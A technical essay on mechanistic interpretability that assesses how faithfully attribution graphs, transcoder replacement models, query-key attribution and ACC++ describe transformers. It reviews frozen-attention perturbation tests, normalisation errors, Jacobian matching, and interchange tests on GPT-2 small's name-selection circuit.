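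In causal abstraction terms, freezing attention changes the low-level model. Such experiments can show that a graph describes a transformer with constant attention weights, which is a different model from the one that answered the question. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in both models for their broader comparison of the local replacement model with the original, so that comparison doesn't test how the model chooses an option either.

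### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position that could supply it. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the two vectors, which we can write in terms of the residual stream x:

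score(q, k) = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers then express each stream vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. These features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct the residual stream itself at each layer, rather than from a transcoder. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features:

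score(q, k) = Σ a_i · b_j · (f_iᵀ · W_QK · g_j) + terms that contain a bias or an error

Here a_i and f_i are the activation and vector of a feature on the query side, and b_j and g_j are those of a feature on the key side. The list of terms, ordered by size, is the query-key attribution. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole 3, so the term can't be divided between them.

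It remains to find out which heads matter for a given edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and a path between them may pass through any head, or none, at each layer. With 16 heads per layer and five layers, that already makes 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, combinations. Autoencoders at every layer avoid the problem because each edge then spans a single layer, which rules out chains of heads across layers. Several heads in that layer can still carry parts of the same edge. The share of an edge from feature s to feature t that head h carries, called its head loading, is

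loading = a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · O_h · V_h · v_s) · α_h(s, t)

where v_s and v_t are the feature vectors, O_h · V_h is the transformation that the head applies to what it moves, and α_h(s, t) is its attention weight. A researcher can start from an edge in the graph, find the heads with the largest loadings, and read their query-key terms.

### Steering the causes of attention

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They rely on other heads that have already marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt, by matching a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

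Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where certain heads read them as keys. As they steered the features negatively, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required steering in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it. If so, freezing attention also exaggerates how much a small group of heads controls.

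The two preferences wouldn't be enough if the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, since both names would then belong to an aunt or uncle. On a prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, the researchers found a more specific match, between a query feature for "Mary" and a key feature for the token after "Mary". They leave open how the model uses position when several names with titles occur. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports a looser match in a rhyming text, between an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a newline that follows an "ee" sound. Because "induction" covers several possible variables, anyone designing an interchange test would have to specify whether the model matches a word, a kind of word or a sound.

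For the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from a query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and features for a context that requires a multiple-choice answer strengthen this tendency. The researchers steered the "correct answer" features negatively on the tokens of option B, and in two other experiments they also injected them on option A or option C. They report that the model's answer changed and that the experiments support the mechanism. These interventions resemble an interchange intervention on the choice, but they use steering strengths rather than values from another run, and they change only what the keys contain.

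A question about bananas shows how much a graph with frozen attention can miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. In both graphs, important edges start from fairly similar features on "banana", but different heads carry them. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The researchers steered one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

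But a model that first recalled the color of bananas and then compared it with the color in the prompt would also answer "No" after this swap. Kamath and colleagues expected this mechanism but found no clear evidence of it. Their case against it relies on what is missing from the graphs. This is weaker evidence than a failed prediction, because reconstruction errors could contain the recalled color.

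### What query-key attribution can predict

In models without positional rotations, the bracket f_iᵀ · W_QK · g_j depends only on a head's weights and the two feature vectors, apart from the effect of normalisation, so it also applies to features that were inactive on the prompt. An experimenter who moves the "correct answer" features from 1945 to 1865 can use the brackets to predict how the head's score for each option changes. An ordinary attribution graph lacks the information to make this prediction.

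The prediction covers the scores but not the whole effect on the model. Attention weights depend on competition between positions, so raising every option's score by the same amount doesn't change them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition and that they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. The head loadings also use the attention weights from the original run, so they omit heads that start attending only after an intervention.

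The change from transcoders to autoencoders also has a drawback. Edges between transcoder features bypass the MLP's nonlinearity, whereas edges between autoencoder features pass through it and rely on gradients. The researchers warn that such edges may be accurate only very near the prompt. Explaining attention thus makes the account of the MLPs more local. It also leaves open how the model computes the "correct answer" features in the first place. They seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the connections between tokens.

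### Tracing attention without a replacement model

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace the causes of attention in the original model, with no trained features. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. For each head that attends from one position to another, it splits the head's query-key matrix into independent channels by singular value decomposition:

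W_QK = Σ σ_k · u_k · v_kᵀ

Channel k multiplies the part of the query-side stream that lies along u_k by the part of the key-side stream that lies along v_k, and scales the product by σ_k. The stream is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. The output of one component in one channel is a candidate signal, and the contributions of all candidates add up to the attention score.

The method uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recalculates the weight after each removal until it falls below k/d, where d is the number of positions available and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 15 positions and k = 2.5, it stops when the weight is below 0.17, which is 2.5 times an equal share. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The method does this separately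 for the query side and the key side, then repeats it for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

Each group of edges therefore comes with an explicit counterfactual that this head would no longer attend strongly to this position without these signals. Unlike query-key attribution, the calculation includes competition between positions. But it covers one head at a time and removes signals instead of swapping them, so it doesn't predict the model's answer. To test the effect on behavior, Franco and colleagues separately removed or amplified signals in a task about names. This changed performance substantially, and much more than changing random signals did.

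The resulting circuits are small. For the names task in Gemma 2 2B, they average 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and another test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. In GPT-2 Small, 63 per cent of the descriptions passed, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma. The researchers intend this test only to distinguish signals from noise, not to measure how good the descriptions are.

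ACC++ traces the attention that an attribution graph freezes, but it stops at the MLPs. An attribution graph replaces the MLPs with features and traces what activates those features. On the question about the war, ACC++ could identify an MLP that marks 1945 as correct, but not what caused the MLP to do so.

### One task, several circuits

The names task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Franco and colleagues varied the wording in 15 ways and changed the order of the names, so that the recipient came first or second in the opening pair. They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model completed correctly and measured how many edges and channels each pair of circuits shared.

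The circuits in GPT-2 Small formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on wording. The multilingual model mGPT reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language.

In GPT-2 Small, the same head moves the recipient's name to the output whether the recipient is named first or second, but different signals direct it. When the prompt begins with "Jack and Kelly" and Jack is the giver, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. When it begins with "Justin and Daniel" and Daniel is the giver, the recipient is the first item, and the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

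This matters for any high-level model with a variable for the recipient. Suppose an experimenter aligned that variable with the "second item" signal. Swaps among prompts in which the recipient comes second might all succeed. But if the signal's label is right, inserting it into the prompt about Justin and Daniel should direct the head to Daniel, the giver. Franco and colleagues didn't run this swap, and circuits with different edges could still behave alike under interventions. But their clusters indicate which pairs of prompts are most likely to refute a single alignment for the whole task.

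### Swapping the correct answer

The same reasoning gives a test for the multiple-choice prompt. The dates 1776, 1945 and 1865 can serve as options for three questions, about American independence, World War II and the American Civil War. If the options stay in the same order, only the correct letter differs among the three sets of options. An experimenter would run one question as the source, record the "correct answer" features on all three options, and insert their recorded values, without amplification, at the same positions in the run on another question. Every later layer should then recompute, including its attention patterns.

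Three questions make nine pairs of base and source, six of which are informative. The frozen graph gets all six wrong and the other three right. If an interchange changed the answer to a new letter, that wouldn't prove that the features mark correctness, because they might carry the letter of the correct option. Relabelling the options in the source distinguishes these two hypotheses. The table gives the predictions for the World War II question, whose original answer is "B".

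| Source question | Letters of 1776, 1945 and 1865 in the source | If the features mark the correct option | If the features carry its letter | If attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A, B, C | A | A | B |
| Civil War | A, B, C | C | C | B |
| Civil War | B, C, A | C | A | B |

Only the last row distinguishes correctness from the letter. The source runs should include only questions that the model answers correctly with the new labels, since changing the labels can affect its answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) notes that performance can also vary with the order of the answer choices. It traces the prediction of the answer's symbol to attention in a few middle layers, which is another reason not to freeze attention.

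If the model still answers "B", the attention scores can help locate the failure. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses query-key scores from some heads to measure which option a model favors, because a model that knows the answer may still give the wrong letter. If the scores move to the third option but the letter stays the same, that would suggest the features select an option but something else supplies the letter. If the scores hardly move, the labelled features carry too little of the choice at their natural values.

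There is also evidence that these features can't explain every multiple-choice answer. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that when the options come before the question, the model processes each option before reaching the question, so it generally can't mark the correct one at that point. Yet some Llama 3 models answer at least 90 per cent of questions correctly in either order. The post also reports that nearly the same heads contribute most directly to the answer in both orders, and takes this as evidence that the main mechanism is something other than "correct answer" features.

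That inference is uncertain because one head can respond to different signals, as the head in GPT-2 Small does for the two orders of names. The post acknowledges that its list of heads might not distinguish the two mechanisms, and it tests only Llama 3 models. An experimenter could test this by repeating the swap in Haiku with the options before the question. If swapping the features on the options then changes nothing, the hypothesis holds only for prompts that begin with the question. For prompts that begin with the options, the variable for the choice would need to be located somewhere after the question.

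## Perturbing a whole replacement model in an 18-layer transformer

Swapping the answers to three history questions would test only one mechanism, but Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of perturbations in general. They concede that their steering experiments are coarse. In these experiments, they usually change a whole supernode, check only whether later features and outputs move in the expected direction, and use the layer range with the largest effect. Ideally, they write, one could predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

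### Influence scores and ablation effects

Two of their tests use the influence scores from the pruning algorithm, which add up the strength of all paths between two nodes. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated (switched off) every active feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

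The second test concerns pairs of features. The researchers ablated each feature in the graph, recorded the activations of later features, and divided each change by the original activation. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and ablation effect averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

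Even a perfectly accurate graph might not reach a correlation of 1, because influence ignores the signs of edges. Suppose one target has incoming edges of 5, −2 and 1, so its value is 4. The first source has an influence of 5/8, or 0.63, and removing it switches the target off, a change of 100 per cent. Another target has edges of 10 and −9, so its value is 1. Its negative source has an influence of only 9/19, or 0.47, but removing it raises the target from 1 to 10, a change of 900 per cent. Influence ranks these two sources in the wrong order even though every edge is accurate. Some of the gap between 0.72 and 1 may therefore come from the score rather than from differences between the two models.

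### Direct effects that cannot fail

Some of the agreement, on the other hand, comes for free. The researchers used constrained patching, which keeps other MLP contributions fixed within a range of layers. Here the range ran from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers later, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Suppose an experimenter multiplies the activation of a source s by m, and a target t reads from the stream before any MLP has recomputed. With attention frozen, the only thing that can reach t is the change in the vectors that s writes. Apart from changes in normalisation, the new pre-activation is

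new h_t = h_t + (m − 1) · A(s→t)

If an edge of 5 feeds into a target with a pre-activation of 4, setting m to 0 lowers the pre-activation to −1, exactly as the graph predicts. This result depends only on the vectors that the source s writes, the vector that the target t reads and the stored attention weights. The prediction would be just as accurate if the transcoder had learned meaningless features, because the calculation doesn't use the original model's MLPs.

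Ameisen and colleagues note that a direct edge is certain to pass if the intervention ends at the layer its target reads from, so, as before, only the effects further downstream provide a real test.

Changing the end of the range shows how much of an effect depends on these later steps. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features mostly promote "DAG" through features such as "say DA", in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers therefore expected the effect of steering "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the end of the range approached the final layer. Once the range includes all the intermediate features, they no longer respond to the steering, and only the direct path from "Analytics" to the output remains.

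The correlation of 0.72 covers features both inside and outside the range, so it includes some effects that were almost certain to agree. Computing it only over features that read from layers beyond the range would be a harder test.

### Three kinds of perturbation

The broadest test compares the internal states of the 18-layer transformer and its local replacement model after the same perturbation at a single token position. The researchers froze attention in both models and allowed features that were inactive on the original prompt to become active in the replacement model.

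One kind of perturbation adds a feature's encoder vector, the direction it reads, to the residual stream. The replacement model is most sensitive to these directions. A second kind adds a random direction, which may fall into dimensions that are relatively inactive in the model. A third changes a feature at an earlier layer and lets the effects spread. Ameisen and colleagues believe this last kind produces the states most like those that occur on ordinary text.

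At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones, then compared the original model's response with the replacement's in two ways. Cosine similarity compares only direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Normalised squared error also takes length into account. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest transcoder, the cosine similarity was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across different layers and kinds of perturbation.

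The two measures are related. Let c be the cosine similarity, r the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's, and let the error be relative to the squared length of the original's response. Then

error = 1 − 2rc + r²

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. The reported averages are therefore consistent with two responses of equal length that point 37 degrees apart. A replacement response 0.6 times as long, at the same angle, would give the same error. A model that predicted no response would have an error of 1, so one layer after the perturbation the replacement model is clearly better than that, but far from exact.

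The discrepancies compound over further layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, but the researchers call the effect on its magnitude catastrophic. Under the formula, a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a replacement response three times too long would give an error of 6.4, much worse than predicting no effect.

Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but the researchers found signs that the direction of their responses to perturbations was slightly less faithful, and their errors in magnitude were worse. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee greater mechanistic faithfulness, even within one family of transcoders trained on the same model.

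Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones. The researchers suggest that cross-layer transcoders may benefit from their shorter paths, which give errors fewer steps to accumulate. Because squared error also depends on the size of the perturbation, for this comparison they scaled each perturbation at layer 5 so that it changed layer 6 by a constant proportion of its magnitude.

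### Normalisation and the size of a response

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains much of the error in magnitude. When a perturbation increases the norm of the residual stream in the original model, the next layer divides the stream by a larger denominator, but the local replacement model keeps the denominator from before the perturbation.

Suppose the stream is the vector (10, 0) and normalisation divides it by its length, which gives (1, 0). If a perturbation doubles the stream to (20, 0), the original model divides by 20, so the next layer still receives (1, 0) and doesn't respond. The replacement still divides by 10, so its next layer receives (2, 0) and responds. If the perturbation instead adds (0, 10) to (10, 0), the original passes on about (0.71, 0.71) and the replacement passes on (1, 1). The replacement's change is about 1.3 times as long as the original's,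 but the cosine similarity between the two changes is 0.92. Over many layers, such errors could distort the length of a response much more than its direction.

Normalisation may also reduce the influence of old information. In the 18-layer model, as in several others, the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that this growth makes space for new information. Instead of deleting old information, a layer can write something larger, which increases the normalisation denominator and so shrinks the old information. If so, a model with fixed denominators lacks one of the ways the original model dampens a perturbation.

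Many steering experiments succeed despite this decay because their criterion is looser than that of the comparison of internal states. The researchers acknowledge that the two results seem at odds. A steering experiment on the Dallas prompt succeeds if "Austin" becomes less likely, whether its logit falls by 2 or by 20. The comparison of internal states counts every error in size and every unexpected change, including changes that hardly affect the answer. A graph can therefore be useful for finding features that influence an answer even if it doesn't predict how much they influence it.

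### Which measurements test approximate abstraction

Approximate abstraction requires a distribution over interventions, a similarity measure for states, and a summary statistic. Most of the numbers above lack at least one of these.

| Measurement | Interventions | What it compares | Approximate abstraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbing the local replacement model | Three kinds of vector, at one position | Internal states, by cosine similarity or squared error, averaged | Yes, between two models with frozen attention |
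| Influence and ablation (0.72) | Removal of each active feature | Rankings of scores and effects | No, because a ranking doesn't predict a state |
| Steering supernodes | A few, chosen for each graph | Direction of change and final answer | Only isolated cases |
| Agreement on the next token | Different prompts, with nothing changed inside | Most likely tokens | Only for the relation between input and output |
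| Graph completeness | None | Share of edges that come from features or tokens | No |

In the first row, the high-level model is the local replacement model, and the alignment map pairs each point in its residual stream with the same point in the original model. Adding a vector v to a stream with value x has the same effect as setting the stream to x + v, so on a given prompt the perturbation counts as an ordinary intervention. The two models have identical unperturbed states, so the difference between their responses equals the difference between their perturbed states.

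The high-level model in this test is about as complicated as the transformer, so a good score would only justify using one large network to reason about another. The test doesn't cover the step from thousands of features to a dozen labelled boxes. Each prompt also has its own local replacement model, so an average over prompts measures how well the construction method works, not how well any single graph does.

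The choice of similarity measure greatly affects the result. Suppose the original stream has a length of 10, and the two models' responses each have a length of 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The two perturbed streams then differ by a vector of length 0.63, about 6 per cent of the original stream's length. If the researchers had compared whole streams instead of responses, the cosine similarity would have been above 0.99, and the models would have looked almost identical.

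The average can also hide failures. A mean cosine similarity of 0.8 could come from responses that all score 0.8, or from four fifths that are perfect and one fifth that point in an unrelated direction. For someone using a graph to predict the effect of a particular intervention, a worst-case score would be more informative than the mean, and exact abstraction would require that score to be perfect.

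None of the three kinds of perturbation inserts values from another prompt, so the scores don't predict interchange intervention accuracy. Results may also depend on details of the intervention that seem minor. Ameisen and colleagues cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which surveyed the choices involved in measuring the faithfulness of circuits, meaning subgraphs that researchers test by ablating the rest of the model. The survey found that scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

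### Agreement on the next token

A much more common measure is how often a replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement model, with attention recomputed as usual and no stored errors, did so about 50 per cent of the time. Agreement increased with the number of features, and cross-layer transcoders agreed with the original more often than per-layer ones.

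Later figures for open models can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in language models that store facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. It reports 98.7 per cent agreement on the most likely token for a replacement model that uses one transcoder per layer and is based on Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open model. This result does not show that replacement models improved from 50 to 98.7 per cent within a year.

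One reason the agreement rates differ is the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that were easy for the original model to predict. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 50 per cent of difficult tokens and 98 per cent of easy ones. With nine easy tokens for every difficult one, overall agreement would be about 93 per cent. The prompts that Mao and colleagues use to trace circuits allow few plausible next tokens. They end with the opening of a structured record, and in one of the three tasks the next entry must be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Agreement on such prompts should be much higher than on varied text with the predictable tokens removed.

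How errors are treated matters even more, because using stored errors guarantees perfect agreement. An agreement figure is therefore meaningful only when reported with the prompts used, how errors were treated, and whether attention could change.

Features can recur in the graphs of a replacement model whose outputs agree almost perfectly with the original model's and still have no detectable effect when removed. Mao and colleagues found this in the same 0.6B model. For each task, they set the ten features that recurred most often in their graphs to zero on held-out examples. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the model's own prediction than removing random features from the same layers did. The difference was 0.259 for deciding what to do with a stored fact, but 0.004, indistinguishable from zero, for extracting facts from a conversation. They restrict the negative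 result for extraction to the MLP pathway that their graphs trace.

### Interventions in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues let attention change during their DifFRACT interventions. Their main model, FLUX.1, generates an image by removing noise in several steps. It processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one position and one denoising step.

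To test a graph, the researchers multiply a feature's activation by a chosen factor, normally at every position and every step. The transcoder computes the output of the MLP that contains the feature, and the rest of the original model runs as usual, including 41 later blocks that the graphs don't cover. The researchers judge the effect on the finished image, so frozen attention or fixed MLP outputs can't guarantee any result.

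The researchers also guarded against confirmation bias. For ten experiments on FLUX.1, annotators received pairs of images generated from the same random noise, one with the intervention and one without. They answered a single question using a fixed set of labels, without knowing which image was which. Five of the experiments had three annotators each. The researchers searched about 150 graphs for interesting cases. This search was exploratory, but they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked.

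Some of the interventions address colour priors, the model's tendency to give certain objects a particular colour. At a matched budget, intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active together with the target. The graph thus contains causal information that activity alone does not provide.

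These experiments test whether a graph helps in choosing which features to change. They don't compare the size of each effect with the graph's edges, so they don't give a faithfulness score like the one for the 18-layer model. The interventions also go well beyond what a graph describes, which is a single step, because the experimenter intervenes at every step. Success is therefore encouraging, but failure would not clearly refute the graph.

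### Accurate outputs from the wrong mechanism

The drift between the two models raises the question of what the transcoder has learned. Since the edges between features are linear, Ameisen and colleagues ask where the nonlinearity of the MLPs goes. Ideally, it reappears as multi-step paths that a reader can follow. Some of the model's complexity also remains in the frozen attention and normalisation. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the transcoder may have learned an unfaithful shortcut, replacing part of the computation with a linear approximation that is often correct.

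The researchers acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function and fail on other inputs. Training does not directly discourage this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The researchers hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer reduce the problem.

Sparsity can actively favour the wrong mechanism. The penalty for the cross-layer transcoder is

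penalty = λ · Σ tanh( c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i )

where a_i is the activation of feature i, ‖W_i‖ is the length of all the vectors it writes, joined into one, and λ and c are constants. Take again the small network that computes u = x in one layer and y = u in the next. A faithful transcoder needs two features, one for each step. If each has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1, and λ and c are both 1, the penalty is 2 · tanh(1), or 1.52. A single cross-layer feature can read x and write to both u and y. Its joined vector has a length of √2, so the penalty is tanh(1.41), or 0.89. Both solutions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, but training prefers the one without an arrow from u to y.

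*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this kind of rewriting. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Two such circuits can't both accurately describe the mechanism, even if both replacement models predict the right token.

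A possible remedy is Jacobian matching, which trains a transcoder to reproduce the slopes of an MLP as well as its outputs. The training objective gets an extra term,

μ · ‖J_T(x) − J_M(x)‖²

where J_T and J_M are the matrices of slopes for the transcoder and the MLP, and μ sets the importance of the term. Calculating a full matrix for every training example would be expensive, but one can estimate the term by comparing how the two respond to small steps in random directions.

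In the network with x, u and y, this would expose the shortcut without any swap. The slope of y with respect to u is 1 in the original and 0 in the replacement, although u and x are equal on every real input. To correct the slope, the transcoder would need a feature that reads u at the second layer. This would restore the step that the cross-layer feature had removed from the graph, so the more faithful graph would have longer paths. The chains of Copenhagen features that the cross-layer transcoder collapsed might reappear for the same reason.

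In the toy model with the repeated data point, adding such a penalty removed the shortcut. In a language model, it should most directly improve predictions of small perturbations one layer later, where the cosine similarity is now about 0.8. The benefit for interchange interventions is less certain because a model can have the right slope at a point and still fail a swap, as the squaring example showed. Matching the MLPs would also leave attention and normalisation frozen.

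### Explaining a substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a philosophical objection to this approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and that the explanation holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. They compare this to how biologists use model organisms, studying a convenient species and inferring by similarity what happens in another. Philosophers of science have long asked when such inferences are legitimate. Šekrst and Geld complain that people in interpretability often question the similarity but seldom test it.

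They also claim that a cross-layer transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's. Two mechanisms with the same outputs would then be equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one corresponded to nothing in the other. This is a fair criticism of next-token agreement, but it doesn't apply to mechanistic faithfulness, which Ameisen and colleagues measured by perturbing both models.

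Šekrst and Geld give the main reply to the objection themselves. In the Dallas experiment, the features come from the transcoder, but the experimenters observe the effect of changing them in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which then answers "Sacramento". If the substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that intervention reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

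Steering adds vectors to the original model's residual stream, and they have real effects there, whatever method produced them. A successful experiment shows that the original model can use a vector in the way its label suggests, but not that it normally produces the vector by the route shown in the graph or treats it as a separate unit. Experimenters also usually steer only a handful of supernodes, while the graph has thousands of edges, and each untested edge is still a claim about the replacement model.

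## Circuits that have faced an interchange test: one success and one failure

Researchers can test a claim about a step inside a model more strictly by stating in advance what the step computes, then copying its value from one prompt to another without amplifying it. Two studies from 2026 did this. One studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, picks a name to end a sentence, and copying the value often produced the predicted name. In the other, on how a newer model tracks a changing number, copying never produced the predicted number.

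### Choosing the right name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is the names task for which Franco and colleagues traced their prompt-specific circuits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does it with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Their algorithm has three steps:

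1. Find the names so far: John, Mary, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Some heads detect the repetition. Subject-inhibition heads bring this information to the last token, where it steers the name-mover heads away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Backup name movers mostly take over if an experimenter disables the main ones.

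Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads reproduce the behaviour and whether the list omits anything or includes anything unnecessary. They tested only a sample of the possible subsets, since 26 heads have about 67 million. They concluded that the results support their explanation but also reveal gaps. Such tests can establish which heads matter, but not that the subject-inhibition heads carry the identity of the repeated name, which the algorithm requires.

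Written as a high-level model, the algorithm has one intermediate variable:

repeated = the name that occurs twice

answer = the other name

In an interchange test, the base could be the sentence above and the source could be the same sentence with Mary as the giver. If an experimenter copies the outputs of the subject-inhibition heads from the source run into the base run, the model should treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John". That answer is wrong for the base sentence, so a model that solves the task is unlikely to produce it without the swap.

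### Three versions of the circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, ran swaps of this kind on three versions of GPT-2 small. The method divides the model into 2,041 edges that link the embedding, heads, MLPs and output. Each prompt has a corrupted twin, in which a third name replaces the giver's, so that no name occurs twice. A component r then receives the input

x_r = Σ [ z · a_w + (1 − z) · ã_w ], over all earlier components w

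where a_w is what w writes on the real prompt and ã_w is what it writes on the twin. The switch z is 1 if the edge from w to r is open and 0 if it is closed.

The procedure condenses a circuit by cutting the least important edges and training a small addition to the weights, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy falls by no more than 0.05 and the model's performance on other text barely declines, and then it repeats. The condensed circuit typically had 58 edges and 24 heads, 17 of them with roles in the account by Wang and colleagues. A frozen circuit, which keeps the original weights, needed 256 edges and 61 heads to match the condensed circuit's accuracy, and 36 of those heads had no published role.

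The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, from three runs with 200 pairs of prompts each.

| What the swap replaces | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (name movers) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Repeated name (subject-inhibition heads) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random heads instead of subject-inhibition heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
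| Sham hypothesis on a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The answer variable barely separates the three versions. Name movers write the answer, so copying their output transfers it, and a model that found the right name by some other rule could score just as well. Swapping the repeated name is a stricter test because the name movers have to compute a new answer from the inserted signal.

Senthil Kumar also tried a coarse version that aligns the variable with the whole circuit, but its scores reach a ceiling and no longer distinguish anything. This is probably because replacing all of a circuit's values makes it output the source's answer, whatever algorithm it uses. Such a test only measures whether the circuit answers the source prompt correctly.

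### What the controls rule out

The random control swaps the same number of edges, but from heads without a published role. It almost never produces the predicted name, so disturbing an arbitrary part of the circuit is not enough to produce it. This also suggests that nearly all the pairs were informative, since even a swap that did nothing would have succeeded on an uninformative pair. The sham control applies the procedure to a task for which nobody has published a map of the heads' roles. It scores near zero, which is evidence that the procedure does not create successes by itself.

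But a swap could also flip the answer by erasing the information about which name is repeated, without replacing it. Nothing would then distinguish the two names, so the model would choose the predicted one about half the time. Senthil Kumar scores the task by whether the right name outranks the other one, and removing the entire condensed circuit lowers median accuracy across eight models from 0.99 to 0.52. If the swaps are scored the same way, a fairer baseline is therefore 0.5 rather than 0.01.

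Suppose the swap transfers the repeated name in a share q of pairs and only erases it in the rest. The score is then

q + (1 − q) / 2

The condensed circuit's score of 0.930 corresponds to a q of 0.86, and the unmodified model's 0.645 corresponds to a q of 0.29. Erasure is therefore a poor explanation for the condensed circuit's result, but it could account for much of the unmodified model's. An experimenter could check this by taking the source values from the corrupted twin, which has no repeated name. If the swap with a proper source scores no higher than this one, it transfers nothing.

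The success is therefore mainly that of the retrained model, which was trained to match outputs, not internal steps. The condensed circuit's outputs are much closer to the original GPT-2's than the frozen circuit's are, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.056 against 0.50 (0 means identical probability distributions). But on the repeated-name swap, the frozen circuit's score is closer to the original's. As with replacement models, similar outputs don't guarantee similar responses to an intervention.

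Senthil Kumar warns that circuit size may also affect the comparison. In a small circuit, most edges carry values from the twin, where no name is repeated, so little competes with the inserted signal. In the unmodified model, everything outside the swapped heads still reflects the original sentence. Cutting the frozen circuit to the condensed circuit's size reduced it to chance accuracy in two of three runs. In the third, it still solved 88.5 per cent of the prompts and scored 0.845 on the swap, well above its usual 0.735. The condensed circuit scored 0.965, which is above the range of 0.910 to 0.945 reported for the main comparison, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

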